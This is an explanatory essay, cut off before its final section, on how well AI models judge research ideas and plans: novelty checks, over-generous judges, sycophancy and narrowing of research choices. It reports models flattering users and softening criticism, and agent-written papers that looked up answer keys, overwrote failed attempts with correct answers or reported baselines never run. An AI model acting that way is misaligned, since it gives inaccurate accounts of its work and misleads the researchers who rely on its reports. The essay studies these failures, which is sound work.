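Proposing ideas that match later papers is not a sign that a model has good ideas. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models in IdeaTaste, matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings from the expert reviewers. They gave its proposals 22.5 out of 100 overall, compared with 46.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which matched far fewer. Zhong and colleagues say that their matching scores measure agreement with a community's choices, not scientific merit.

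In alignment research, there can be a large difference between predicting what researchers will study and advising them well. A model asked in 2024 to predict the next year of interpretability research would probably have done well by proposing more reverse-engineering of neural networks. The teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic later moved away from that goal. If they were right to, the best advice in 2024 would have matched the following year's papers badly. Models' suggestions may also come to match later papers more closely without the models' judgment improving. Researchers already write some papers with AI help, and if they take up the questions that models suggest, the models will appear to have predicted them.

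Neither study of question choice measured how valuable the questions were for safety. IdeaTaste covers machine learning systems, code generation, world models (learned simulations of an environment) and automated research. A proposal in any of these fields could match a published paper perfectly and only make AI more capable. SnyderBench graders judged what a study would teach about American politics, where an interesting answer is often enough to justify a question. An alignment question also has to matter for what developers should do, and judging that depends on forecasts about future systems that graders can't check.

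Choosing a question and working without a clear standard for success are separate difficulties, though many alignment projects involve both. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE: Can AI models judge AI safety research proposals?*, one of the benchmark's creators distinguished taste in research that is easy to verify from taste in research that is hard to verify. TasteVal tests experiments where results are easy to verify, and SnyderBench tests questions where they are not. Comparing them therefore can't show how much of the models' trouble comes from choosing questions and how much from the lack of a clear standard. The low marks in Kapoor's test suggest that the lack of a standard hurts performance even when somebody else has chosen the question.

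The invented team's project on planted secrets is the one most like TasteVal, because the team can score each auditing method. If the team chooses it, a strong model's advice on the next experiment could be as good as an expert's, provided the team checks that improvements are larger than chance variation. No comparable evidence supports relying on the model to decide whether the project is worth six months. Anthropic warns that a poor initial direction can waste substantial time or resources, and a model that designs experiments well can make a poor direction look attractive. Before reading the proposed design, the team could write down what it would do differently depending on the result, because a better experiment won't help if every result would lead to the same decision.

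## Can a model's criticism of a research plan be trusted?

Suppose a team asks a model to find faults in its written plan for a detector. The model may miss a fault, or it may detect the fault but understate it. Either way, the team reads that its plan looks promising, but the remedies differ. A model that misses faults needs more information, such as earlier papers or results from a small trial. A model that understates them may already have enough information, and rewording the request may get it to describe the fault plainly.

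### Has somebody done it already?

A critic should notice when an idea isn't new. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts in natural language processing to look for copied ideas in 50 AI-written research documents. Most of the documents came from the scaffold that Si and colleagues built for their 2024 study. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (every step of the method matches one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant the method borrowed heavily from two or three papers.

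Gupta and Pruthi then checked every score of 4 or 5 with the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) were copied or heavily borrowed. The figure is 36% if it includes cases where Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors.

One copied proposal was among the examples that Si and colleagues had published. It proposed measuring a model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph", which an earlier paper had called a weighted adjacency matrix. The rest of the method matched that paper step by step. The reviewers in the 2024 study had not noticed the copying, probably because they were scoring novelty and not searching for a source.

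The experts were told to presume copying, which may have made them too ready to find it, and they read no human proposals for comparison. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is also old. So the 24% figure is weak evidence about today's models, but how the copying went undetected still matters to anyone who asks a model whether an idea is new.

Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals, then tested whether two models could detect the copying under three conditions.

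| What the model could use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and the original paper | 89% | 89% |
| The proposal and a search of the literature | 51% | 69% |
| The proposal and its own memory | 1% | 33% |

The models could recognize a copy when shown the original, but often failed to find the original themselves. GPT-4o probably leads in the last row because it wrote the disguised versions. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, a research search tool, caught none of the 36 proposals tried on them.

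Novelty is harder to judge when an idea overlaps with earlier work without copying a whole method, because the judge must decide how much the overlap matters. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) built a test of this from reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. They selected accepted papers with top ratings whose originality most reviewers praised and none disputed, and rejected papers with the opposite record. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write ideas in a single pass, without any literature to draw on, and assumed that these were less novel than the praised papers.

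Six Claude and GPT models judged the ideas. When judging the human ideas one at a time, the models scored between 61 and 81 out of a perfect 100, even though the ideas came from opposite ends of the conference's ratings.

Small changes in wording had large effects. In one version of the test, the judge is told that reviewers at a top conference found one of two ideas novel and the other not, and has to pick the novel one. Leaving out the sentence about reviewers cut GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points on pairs of one human and one generated idea, and changed its verdict on 55.8% of those pairs. Whether or not the assumption about generated ideas holds, one of two opposite verdicts on the same pair must be wrong.

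On pairs of human-written ideas, the same change of wording shifted Claude Opus 4.6's results by 21 points and GPT-5.4's by only about 7. A team that tested both judges on published papers would have trusted GPT-5.4 more, even though it failed on the model-written ideas it was meant to judge.

Searching the literature helped less than Gupta and Pruthi's results might suggest. Giving the judge five related abstracts raised accuracy by at most 16 points, and only for some models. Sternlicht and colleagues looked at ten cases where the abstracts led the judge to change a right verdict to a wrong one. In one, the judge had correctly called a combination of two concepts novel, but after reading separate papers on each concept, it dismissed the idea as a combination of existing ingredients. A search can settle whether an idea is novel if it finds a single paper that the idea copies, but otherwise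 someone still has to judge whether the new part is worth anything.

More expensive judges didn't solve the problem either. GPT-5.6 Sol, with unlimited web searches and its highest reasoning effort, cost ten times as much as Opus 4.6 with the simple search and scored 11 points lower. A model given a plain request also beat two systems that other researchers had built specifically to check novelty.

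A computer science professor did much better. Without knowing which ideas were human, the professor compared 30 pairs, including 25 that the strongest judge had got wrong, and chose the human idea every time, taking about ten minutes per pair. Only one person was tested, and the pairs came from extremes where the answer should be clear, but the result suggests that the models were missing something an expert could see.

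A model can explain its verdict fluently and still be wrong. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) used 1,381 research ideas that experts had judged, and found that models' reasoning about novelty resembled the experts' but their verdicts differed. For the hypothetical team, the useful part of a novelty check is the list of papers it returns. The team can read the closest three itself, and it should also search for the problem under other names, since the copied proposal went unnoticed because things in it had been renamed.

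### Judges that rarely reject an idea

A larger survey suggests that models have trouble with weak ideas in general. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 26 models propose hypotheses for puzzles from recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. The preprints' authors then rated the hypotheses from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue them. More than 5,000 scientists supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

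Three AI judges rated hypotheses on the same scale as the scientists. The scientists gave weak ideas harsh scores, but the models placed nearly everything in the upper middle. No model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' on any measure. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores widened the spread by only a third of a point. They did somewhat better when comparing two hypotheses directly, with accuracies of 53% to 61%, close to the range on TASTE. But rewording the question in a logically equivalent way changed their preferences.

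The judges also favored AI-written hypotheses. DeepSeek R1 gave them 7.30 for novelty, against 6.20 for the authors' own, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 against 4.36. The scientists' ratings did not support such a gap. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may use the scale better, but a team that uses a model to write ideas should still discount a model's judgment of their originality.

Models also rarely proposed that an expected effect is absent. Authors did this in only 0.8% of papers, but in 90.6% of those cases none of the models did. A critic with the same habit would be a poor guide in alignment, where the most important finding is often that a safety method doesn't work. The team's detector is based on the assumption that a model's activations change in a consistent way when it recognizes a test. A good critic would ask early on what the team would see if the activations didn't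 change that way.

Training can partly correct this failing. Bao and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' preferences. It then agreed with the scientists more than the untrained judges did, and more than reviewers agreed with one another. Alignment research has no collection of expert ratings nearly as large as the one they used. The model would also have learned the scientists' habits, including a preference for ideas that resemble their own work.

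### Reading the text or running the code

AI reviews of finished papers give some evidence of which faults models catch, because a paper's claims can be checked against its code and results. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents produce 117 computer science papers, from idea to final draft. The existing Stanford Agentic Reviewer scored the text of each paper. The three agents then reviewed all the papers with access to the code and logs, and finally people inspected everything.

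| Agent that wrote the paper | Average score, text only | Average score, with code and logs | Papers that didn't match their own files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% |

The text-only reviewer rated Claude Code's papers slightly above the average human submission to ICLR 2025, but it was bad at telling good human papers from bad ones. Human reviewers scored accepted papers an average of 1.52 points above rejected ones, while the AI reviewer's average scores for the two groups differed by only 0.25 points. Zhang and colleagues judged from its reviews that it would have accepted 52% of the papers the conference rejected.

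The two columns of scores came from different reviewing systems, so access to the files isn't the only difference between them. But people also found problems that weren't visible in the papers' text. The reported results or settings didn't match the files in nearly a third of Claude Code's papers and over three quarters of Kimi Code's. Some papers reported baselines that the agent had never run. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference, and that even the agents that read the code were too generous.

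*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites another study, in which ten of 37 manuscripts from autonomous systems passed automated review, and human reviewers then found fabricated or unsupported claims in the accepted work. The choice of reviewing model also matters a great deal. Torres (2026), in issue *No. 032* of a newsletter on AI in science, describes a preprint in which recommendations on the same papers varied sixfold from one model to another.

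The largest experiment on this point is *A Society of AI Scientists*, by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) dates it to November 19, 2026. For twelve weeks, 936 agents belonging to 35 human-run laboratories shared a preprint server and chat rooms. People set the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents produced 936 studies, mostly on small open language models, and reviewed one another's work. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes in detail how good the reviews were.

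One laboratory's agents founded a journal whose text-only referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. But the referees also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions disclosed the limitation. The referees were responding to the mention of a weakness, whether or not it still undermined the result.

When the referees stopped work during a credit outage, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and a third overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. The editor's warning led another agent to discover that benchmark answers had leaked into its experiment, and it withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy dropped from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was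 no longer statistically significant.

Another editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into small programs and ran them on the submitted data. Of the 156 criticisms the referees had called major, 77 (49%) overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 (20%) they had called minor. The referees' severity ratings were therefore only a rough guide to which criticisms would overturn the conclusion.

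The agents reliably checked numbers against files but interpreted the numbers badly. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed. Many agents ran on models from the same families, and Maier reports that they shared blind spots, so a second agent's approval added less than it seemed to.

The study's main result, which Times Higher Education reported as more rigor but far fewer new concepts than in human work, should be treated with caution for the same reason. The figures for rigor came from two Gemini models that read only the text, and all 21 text-only judging set-ups the researchers tested failed a basic check with scrambled text. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which ran a structured process for replicating results. The finding about new concepts has better support. Among papers on continual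 learning, which means teaching a model new things without it forgetting old ones, 90% of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark or similar contribution, compared with 20% of the agents' studies.

A research plan has no results to check, so a model that criticizes one usually has only the text to judge, as the text-only referees did. The team can improve on this by giving the model something to run. For example, an agent could count how many of 50 labeled examples from the first detector plan contain a written suspicion. If all 50 do, the team can see the labeling fault before training a detector. The count can't show whether the detector would work on a future model that hides its suspicions, which remains a matter of judgment.

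### Why models soften their criticism

Companies train assistants partly on human approval. In the usual method, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. A second model, called a preference model, learns to predict these choices. The assistant then answers many requests, and training reinforces whatever the preference model scores highly. If people even slightly favor answers that agree with them, the assistant learns to agree.

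*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) summarizes a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, which found evidence that both human raters and the preference models trained on their choices favored agreeable answers over correct ones. Raters can do this without wanting flattery, because they often can't tell which answer is correct, and a well-written answer that supports their own view looks right to them.

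In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users so heavily. OpenAI explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". The software developer Simon Willison quoted this explanation in a blog post, where his favorite example was a user's report that ChatGPT had praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick and encouraged a $30,000 investment. OpenAI later trained its models with a reward aimed specifically at reducing sycophancy.

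An advisor trained to earn high ratings from researchers could learn to suggest ideas much like their own. In the study by Bao and colleagues, scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own work, although they rated those hypotheses as less novel.

People also find it hard to notice that an assistant is flattering them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites work in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. It concludes that such models raise people's confidence in their hypotheses without bringing them closer to the truth. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes experiments on personal conflicts in which people who got sycophantic advice felt more justified, were less willing to apologize and were more likely to say they'd use the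 model again. Those experiments concerned quarrels, which may have no right answer, and researchers may react differently because they are used to criticism. But researchers are not immune. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, a LessWrong post, warns that a growing number of people wrongly believe they have made a scientific discovery with a model's help.

A simple calculation shows how little praise from such an advisor is worth. Suppose, as an illustration, that half of all plans are sound, and that a flattering advisor approves 90% of the sound plans and 80% of the unsound ones. The chance that an approved plan is sound is then

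0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 53%

so approval has moved the team only from 50% to 53%. If the advisor approved just 30% of the unsound plans, approval would raise the chance to 75%. The flattering advisor's rare criticism is more informative. It rejects 10% of sound plans and 20% of unsound ones, so a rejection lowers the chance to 33%. A team that knows its advisor flatters should pay little attention to praise and look closely at any objection it does make.

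### Whose idea it is, and what the user hopes to hear

To measure sycophancy, researchers keep a question's content fixed and change something that shouldn't affect the answer. The UK AI Security Institute wrote the same content as a question, a plain statement, a belief and a conviction, attributed the view to either "I" or "the user", and tested the versions on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) reports that models in controlled experiments published that year were substantially more sycophantic in response to statements than to questions, and more still when the user spoke in the first person. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found the same first-person effect. In that study, users' opinions overrode the models' learned knowledge regardless of the expertise the users claimed.

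Researchers may get more reliable criticism if they ask a question without stating their own view. "Will this detector generalize to larger models?" gives the model less to agree with than "I think the detector will generalize to larger models."

Sycophancy also depends on the setting. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, cites research in which conversational feedback produced more sycophancy than a request framed as an evaluation task. It also cites a finding that the follow-up "Are you sure?" made models change their answer 46% of the time and lowered their overall performance by 17%. A researcher who defends a plan against the model's first objection may therefore lead the model to drop a valid objection. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that a user's earlier conversations can make a model more agreeable, which is a reason to ask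 for criticism in a new conversation with any memory feature switched off.

Models also respond to labels that say who wrote a text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites a study in which AI judges paid more attention to the label than to the content. Another found that they most preferred texts labeled as an expert's, followed by texts labeled as human and then texts labeled as a language model's. In a third, commercial judges scored the same blog posts higher when they were labeled as Claude's and lower when they were labeled as Gemini's. So even if the researcher's name is hidden, mentioning a famous laboratory in the plan may still bias the model.

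Measurements of sycophancy can mislead. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* found that, on one benchmark, moving an instruction from the user's objection to the original question reversed the measured effect between two models. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object that researchers claim to measure flattery without asking people how they perceive the answers. This objection matters less for a research plan, because a reply that leaves out a fault in the plan can harm the team even if nobody is offended.

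Nearly all of this evidence comes from factual questions, politics, medicine and personal advice. No test found so far takes a research plan and changes only whose plan it is. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tests how tag questions like the one in its title affect 106 models, which is related, but a tag question changes the answer the user seems to hope for, not whose plan it is. Models could be less sycophantic about research, because criticism is normal there and training texts include many harsh reviews. They could also be more sycophantic, because a plan's weaknesses are a matter of opinion and a model can overlook them without stating anything false. A team would have to test its own advisor to find out how sycophantic it is about research plans.

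### One plan, three framings

The invented team can run such a test in an afternoon, because it has kept the first version of its detector plan, with the faulty labels, as well as the repaired one. It opens a new conversation for each request and changes one sentence:

- "I wrote this plan."
- "A colleague wrote this plan."
- "I have doubts about this plan."

Everything else stays the same, including the instruction to name the most serious fault and estimate the chance that the project will produce a usable detector. The team submits each version of the plan ten times under each framing, for 60 requests in all. The table shows invented results.

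| Framing | Faulty plan: replies that name the label problem | Faulty plan: average chance of success | Repaired plan: replies that claim a fatal fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| My plan | 3 of 10 | 70% | 0 of 10 |
| A colleague's plan | 8 of 10 | 55% | 1 of 10 |
| A plan I doubt | 9 of 10 | 35% | 6 of 10 |

In this example the model can find the label problem, since it names it eight times for the colleague, but it softens its criticism by usually leaving the problem out when the plan's author asks. If it had named the problem at most once under each of the three framings, the team would conclude that it misses the fault, and politer or blunter wording would not help.

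Expressing doubt led the model to find the fault in the faulty plan nine times, but also to condemn the repaired plan six times out of ten. With the colleague's framing, the model found nearly as many real faults and invented far fewer. A team that ignored the last column and looked only at the faulty plan would wrongly conclude that expressing doubt works best.

An experienced researcher's doubts are weak evidence against a plan, so an advisor might reasonably lower its estimate of the plan's chance of success a little. But the labels are faulty whoever wrote the plan, so the number of replies that name this problem shouldn't depend on the framing. That makes the count a better measure than the score. It is also better than tone, because an assistant can be supportive and still offer criticism, as *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) points out.

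Ten replies per framing are barely enough. If framing made no difference, a gap as large as 3 versus 8 out of 10 would still appear about 7% of the time. With 30 replies each and the same proportions, chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap. Repeating the request shows only how the model treats this plan, so the team should try several old plans whose faults it now knows. *SyPS* (2026) has more wordings to choose from, including requests for reassurance and for a judgment independent of the user's view.

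The team shouldn't tell the model that it is being tested or reveal the label problem in the request. The team also shouldn't assume that the result will last, because a new version of the model may behave differently, and the novelty judges changed their verdicts after much smaller edits than these.

### When a model is told to be harsh

Many people try to counter a model's flattery by asking for brutal criticism, but this changes its reviews of good plans as well as bad ones. Suppose a model told to be harsh reports a fatal flaw in 90% of unsound plans and 70% of sound ones. If half of all plans are sound, a plan with a reported fatal flaw still has a 44% chance of being sound, only slightly less than the 50% chance it had before the review.

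Those figures are invented, and direct tests of harsh instructions on research plans are lacking, but several results show the danger. The journal referees who objected to corrected papers had learned nothing from the correction. In the novelty study by Sternlicht and colleagues, the standard instructions warned judges not to credit trivial contributions. Removing that warning lowered Opus 4.6's score on human ideas by 6.7 points but raised GPT-5.4's by 10, so the warning had improved one model's judgments and worsened the other's. Instructing a model not to be sycophantic is also unreliable and, as *SWAYed by False Premises* notes, can backfire.

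A small chemistry experiment shows both errors in the same conversations. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, gave the free version of ChatGPT one correct set of laboratory results and five versions with a planted error. When asked neutrally, the model found three of the five errors. Lavinda then asked whether it was sure and said that a teaching assistant thought the results contained a mistake, without saying where. The model found the other two errors. It also raised speculative concerns about the correct results, though it kept its correct calculation.

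The model didn't always fix an error correctly after finding it. In one version, it noticed on the second request that the experiment's scale was wrong, but kept a conclusion that held only at the wrong scale. The study had six conversations, one correct case and a single grader who knew the answers, so it is a demonstration and can't be used to estimate rates. It also can't separate the effect of the teaching assistant's authority from the effect of a second look. Its design is still the right one for studying harshness, because a test with only faulty plans would reward a model that objects to everything.

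The team can ask the model for checkable reasons rather than for severity. For each objection, the model would quote the part of the plan at fault, say what would go wrong, and describe the quickest observation that would disprove the objection. For example, "The labels are biased" is too vague to check. A more useful objection would be "Every positive example contains a written suspicion, and reading 50 of them would confirm or refute this," which the team could settle in half an hour. Some good objections, such as doubts about future models, have no quick check and would look weak by this standard, so the team should list them separately and discuss them.

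It also helps to let the model say that it found nothing serious, because a model asked for the five worst flaws will list five, even if the plan has only one.

### What the developers ask of their models

Both leading American developers have written rules against softened criticism. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks Claude to give honest opinions, even when they are unwelcome, and to point out when a course of action seems mistaken while respecting the person's decision. Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", so it may choose what to emphasize and put things kindly, but it shouldn't mislead people or be deliberately vague.

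OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Its 2025 editions include a section on sycophancy, which states that the facts in an answer shouldn't change with how a user phrases the question, and that a model asked to critique a user's work should act as a firm sounding board rather than just offer praise.

Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to change people's minds only through legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. It adds that if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. The 2025 editions of the Model Spec tell models not to steer users in pursuit of their own agenda, including by leaving out relevant facts or selectively emphasizing some views. An advisor can break these rules without flattering anyone,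 for instance by always describing one line of research in more detail than its rivals.

The three-framing test is close to a direct check on OpenAI's rule about phrasing. A model breaks that rule if it agrees more readily because the user wrote "I believe", and the experiments on first-person wording suggest that recent models have done so on general questions. Training helps only to a limited extent. Of the ten faults in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the agents improved least on sycophancy.

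None of these measurements shows whether the models comply when a researcher asks them to criticize a plan. Even if they always did, that would fix only one of the two failures, because a model can give its honest opinion of a plan and still miss a flaw in it.

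## Do models draw researchers towards the same few projects?

Homogenization is the narrowing of a group's ideas when its members use the same or similar models. It could happen in alignment research because the best project for one team is often the best for other teams too, so teams that ask the same model may all end up on the same project. This could leave the field worse off even if the model gives every researcher its honest opinion and is right each time.

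Suppose ten teams each choose between two projects. A successful result would be worth 10 units to the field on project A and 8 on project B. Any team has a 30% chance of success on either, independently of the others, and a second success on the same project adds nothing. For a team working alone, A is the right choice, with an expected value of 3 units against 2.4. But if all ten teams choose A, the expected total is

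10 × (1 − 0.7^10) = 9.7 units

while five teams on each project would produce

(10 + 8) × (1 − 0.7^5) = 15.0 units

The advice was right for any one team and wrong for ten teams at once.

Researchers can't see this convergence by looking only at their own results. Web search had a similar effect before chatbots existed. *Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine* reanalyzed an experiment in which people listed up to five uses for an item, with or without Google. Most people listed all five, so counting each person's answers revealed little. The paper then pooled the answers of randomly drawn groups of up to 40 people and counted the distinct uses. In all 20 analyses, as group size increased, the groups without Google came to have more distinct uses than those with it.

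### Stories and toys

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, measured both effects. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story and randomly assigned each writer to one of three groups: no AI help, the option to request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, or the option to request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help.

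Stories by writers who could request five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, meaning how publishable the story seemed. Writers who did poorly on a creativity test gained the most, and those who did best gained almost nothing.

To compare the stories with one another, Doshi and Hauser turned each into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. On a 100-point scale, access to one idea from the model made a story 0.87 points more similar to the average of the other stories in its group. The scores of unaided writers spanned only 8.1 points, so the shift covers about a tenth of the normal range. Access to five ideas produced a only slightly smaller shift of 0.72 points. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better with the model but the group produces a narrower range of stories.

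*ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) reports a more dramatic result from reanalysing experiments by Lee and Chung. Participants had each submitted one idea for a creative task, and the original analysis had found that ChatGPT users' ideas were more original and useful. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Among people who used ChatGPT, 94% of the ideas overlapped with somebody else's (Mack Institute, *New in Nature*), and nine people independently chose the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle" (Axios, *Study*, 2025). People who worked without ChatGPT produced entirely unique ideas (Penn Today).

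Lee and Chung rated ideas one at a time, so nine similar toys could each earn a good rating. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that the overlap was unsurprising because the ideas "all come from the same underlying distribution." Copies of a model share the same training, whereas people approach a question with different memories and interests.

The participants used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old, and inventing a toy is a small task. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) gives a broader estimate, from six experiments with 1,017 participants. Working with generative AI reduced the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of 0.40 to 1.33. Leaving out one outlier lowered the estimated reduction to 0.66.

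Exposure to AI ideas doesn't always make a group's ideas more alike. In one study, more than 800 people read ideas from ChatGPT or from earlier participants before adding their own. Heavy exposure to AI ideas made the collection more varied, though no more creative. Participants read examples instead of asking the AI for ideas to use, which may explain why the collection didn't narrow. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that earlier studies covered only a few fixed combinations of agents, tasks and users, so they offer little guidance on when to expect narrowing.

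### From toys to science

Evidence about working scientists is less direct. Hao, Xu, Li and Evans (*Nature*, 2026) found that AI tools expand scientists' individual impact but narrow the focus of science. An earlier version of their paper covered 67.9 million papers from 1980 to 2024, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). "AI" in that study includes everything from traditional machine learning to recent language models. Chatbots did not exist for most of the period, so their advice can't explain most of the narrowing. A plausible alternative is that AI methods draw scientists to questions with plenty of data.

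Researchers also crowd into the same topics without help from a model. *Study of 7.2 million papers* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a preprint on computer science from 1990 to 2025, which suggests that a major AI breakthrough can attract so much attention that the variety of other ideas shrinks. To show that models make crowding worse, a study has to compare them with people, who already follow fashions.

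Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, made that comparison on a large scale. They took 155 research areas in 12 fields, from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind. For each run, they gave a model the titles and abstracts of five related papers and asked for one new research idea. They combined five models with five methods of generating ideas, ranging from a single request to a tournament between competing hypotheses. All but the simplest method could also search for more papers. The runs produced 219,655 usable ideas, which Tang and Yang compared with human papers on three main measures:

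- Breadth is the average distance between the embeddings of two ideas in the same research area. A set of identical ideas would score 0. The comparison group is an equal number of papers drawn from those the models started from.
- Distance from the starting papers is how far an idea lies from the average embedding of the five papers behind it. The comparison group is later human papers that cite at least one of the five.
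- Coverage is the share of next year's main topics that appear anywhere in the ideas. The main topics are the most frequent 10% of keywords in the field's papers that year. The comparison group is again the later papers that cite a starting paper.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Coverage of next year's topics | 28.5% | 36.5% |

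AI ideas were therefore 7.5% less spread out than human papers. The gap is modest, but it appeared with all five models, with all five methods and in 11 of the 12 fields (all but mathematics).

The difference in distance is larger, about 21%, but harder to interpret. A human paper counts as a follow-up if it cites just one of the five starting papers, perhaps for a technique it borrowed, while the models had to build on all five. The models' more uniform writing could also explain part of the gap in breadth. Many different people wrote the human abstracts, and some differences in style may show up in the embeddings as differences in content.

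Four of the five models were small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters, so the averages mostly describe models that few researchers would choose as advisors. The fifth, GPT-5.4, did worse on breadth than any of the small ones, at 0.518 against 0.585 for the matching human papers. It was also the only model whose ideas fell in areas cited about as heavily as the human follow-up papers. Tang and Yang estimated this from the citations of the 20 human papers nearest to each idea, which only weakly predict how often a single paper gets cited (a correlation of 0.155). Still, the pattern matches the story experiment, with better individual ideas but a narrower set.

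Telling a model to be original doesn't solve the problem. One method, Agent Laboratory, prompts the model for an idea "unlike anything seen before" and tells it to make each new output very different from the last. Its ideas were the furthest from the starting papers, with a distance of 0.382, close to the human figure, but they also had the lowest breadth of the five methods, 0.541. The ideas apparently differed from the literature in similar ways, so a researcher who asks for one may find it original without seeing how much it resembles the others.

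The narrowing also affected questions more than methods. Only 10.5% of the AI ideas contained a research question that wasn't in the five starting papers, while 90.4% contained a new method. If alignment researchers gave a model recent papers and asked what to do next, a similar tendency would keep them working on the questions in those papers with new methods.

### How 120 agents chose a safety project

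The most relevant test is "Many agents, few projects", a study in which Averroes Labs let 120 frontier AI agents each choose their own AI safety project. Fantl (2026) summarizes the result in *Dear autonomous researcher*, a letter addressed to such agents. When the agents chose freely, they crowded together about as much as if they had been split evenly over some 60 projects. A weighted random draw raised that figure to about 890.

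These figures are effective numbers of projects, meaning the number of equally popular projects that would produce the crowding observed. A plain count of projects would treat a project with 50 agents the same as a project with one. A common way to calculate the effective number starts from the chance that two randomly chosen agents have the same project. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of agents on each project, then

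effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Suppose half the agents choose one project and the rest split evenly among five others. The squared shares add up to 0.5² + 5 × 0.1² = 0.30, so the effective number of projects is 1/0.30 ≈ 3.3, although agents are working on six. *Agora* (2026), a system that lets research agents share their work, uses a similar measure for groups of ideas. That measure equals the number of groups when all are the same size and falls towards 1 as ideas concentrate in one group.

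An effective number of 890 makes sense as an estimate of how rarely two agents choose the same project. It can't be a count of the projects chosen, since 120 agents could choose at most 120. If Averroes Labs used the inverse of the chance that two agents choose the same project, the figure can be translated into pairs of agents, of which there are 120 × 119 / 2 = 7,140.

| | Choosing freely | Choosing by draw |
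|---|---|---|
| Effective number of projects | 60 | 890 |
| Pairs of agents on the same project | 119 | 8 |
| Average number of other agents on an agent's project | 2 | 0.13 |

An agent that chose freely would share its project with two others on average, while under the draw most agents would have a project to themselves. The estimate of 890 is imprecise because it is based on only eight pairs. Five pairs would have given about 1,430, and twelve about 600. With either figure, the draw would have spread the agents out far more than their free choices did.

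Whether two plans count as the same project also depends on how finely someone sorts them. *Agora* loosened its threshold because nearly identical experiments counted as separate ideas when their descriptions contained different scores. A stricter or looser definition of "the same" could change both Averroes figures considerably, so comparing them is more informative than looking at either one alone.

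An effective number of 60 may be tolerable with 120 agents, since some overlap is useful as a check, but the problem grows with the number of agents. If 10,000 agents chose with the same tendencies, each would share its project with about 167 others, compared with 11 under the draw. According to Averroes Labs, people spread out far more than agents do, although the letter gives no figure for people.

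### Why agents coincide

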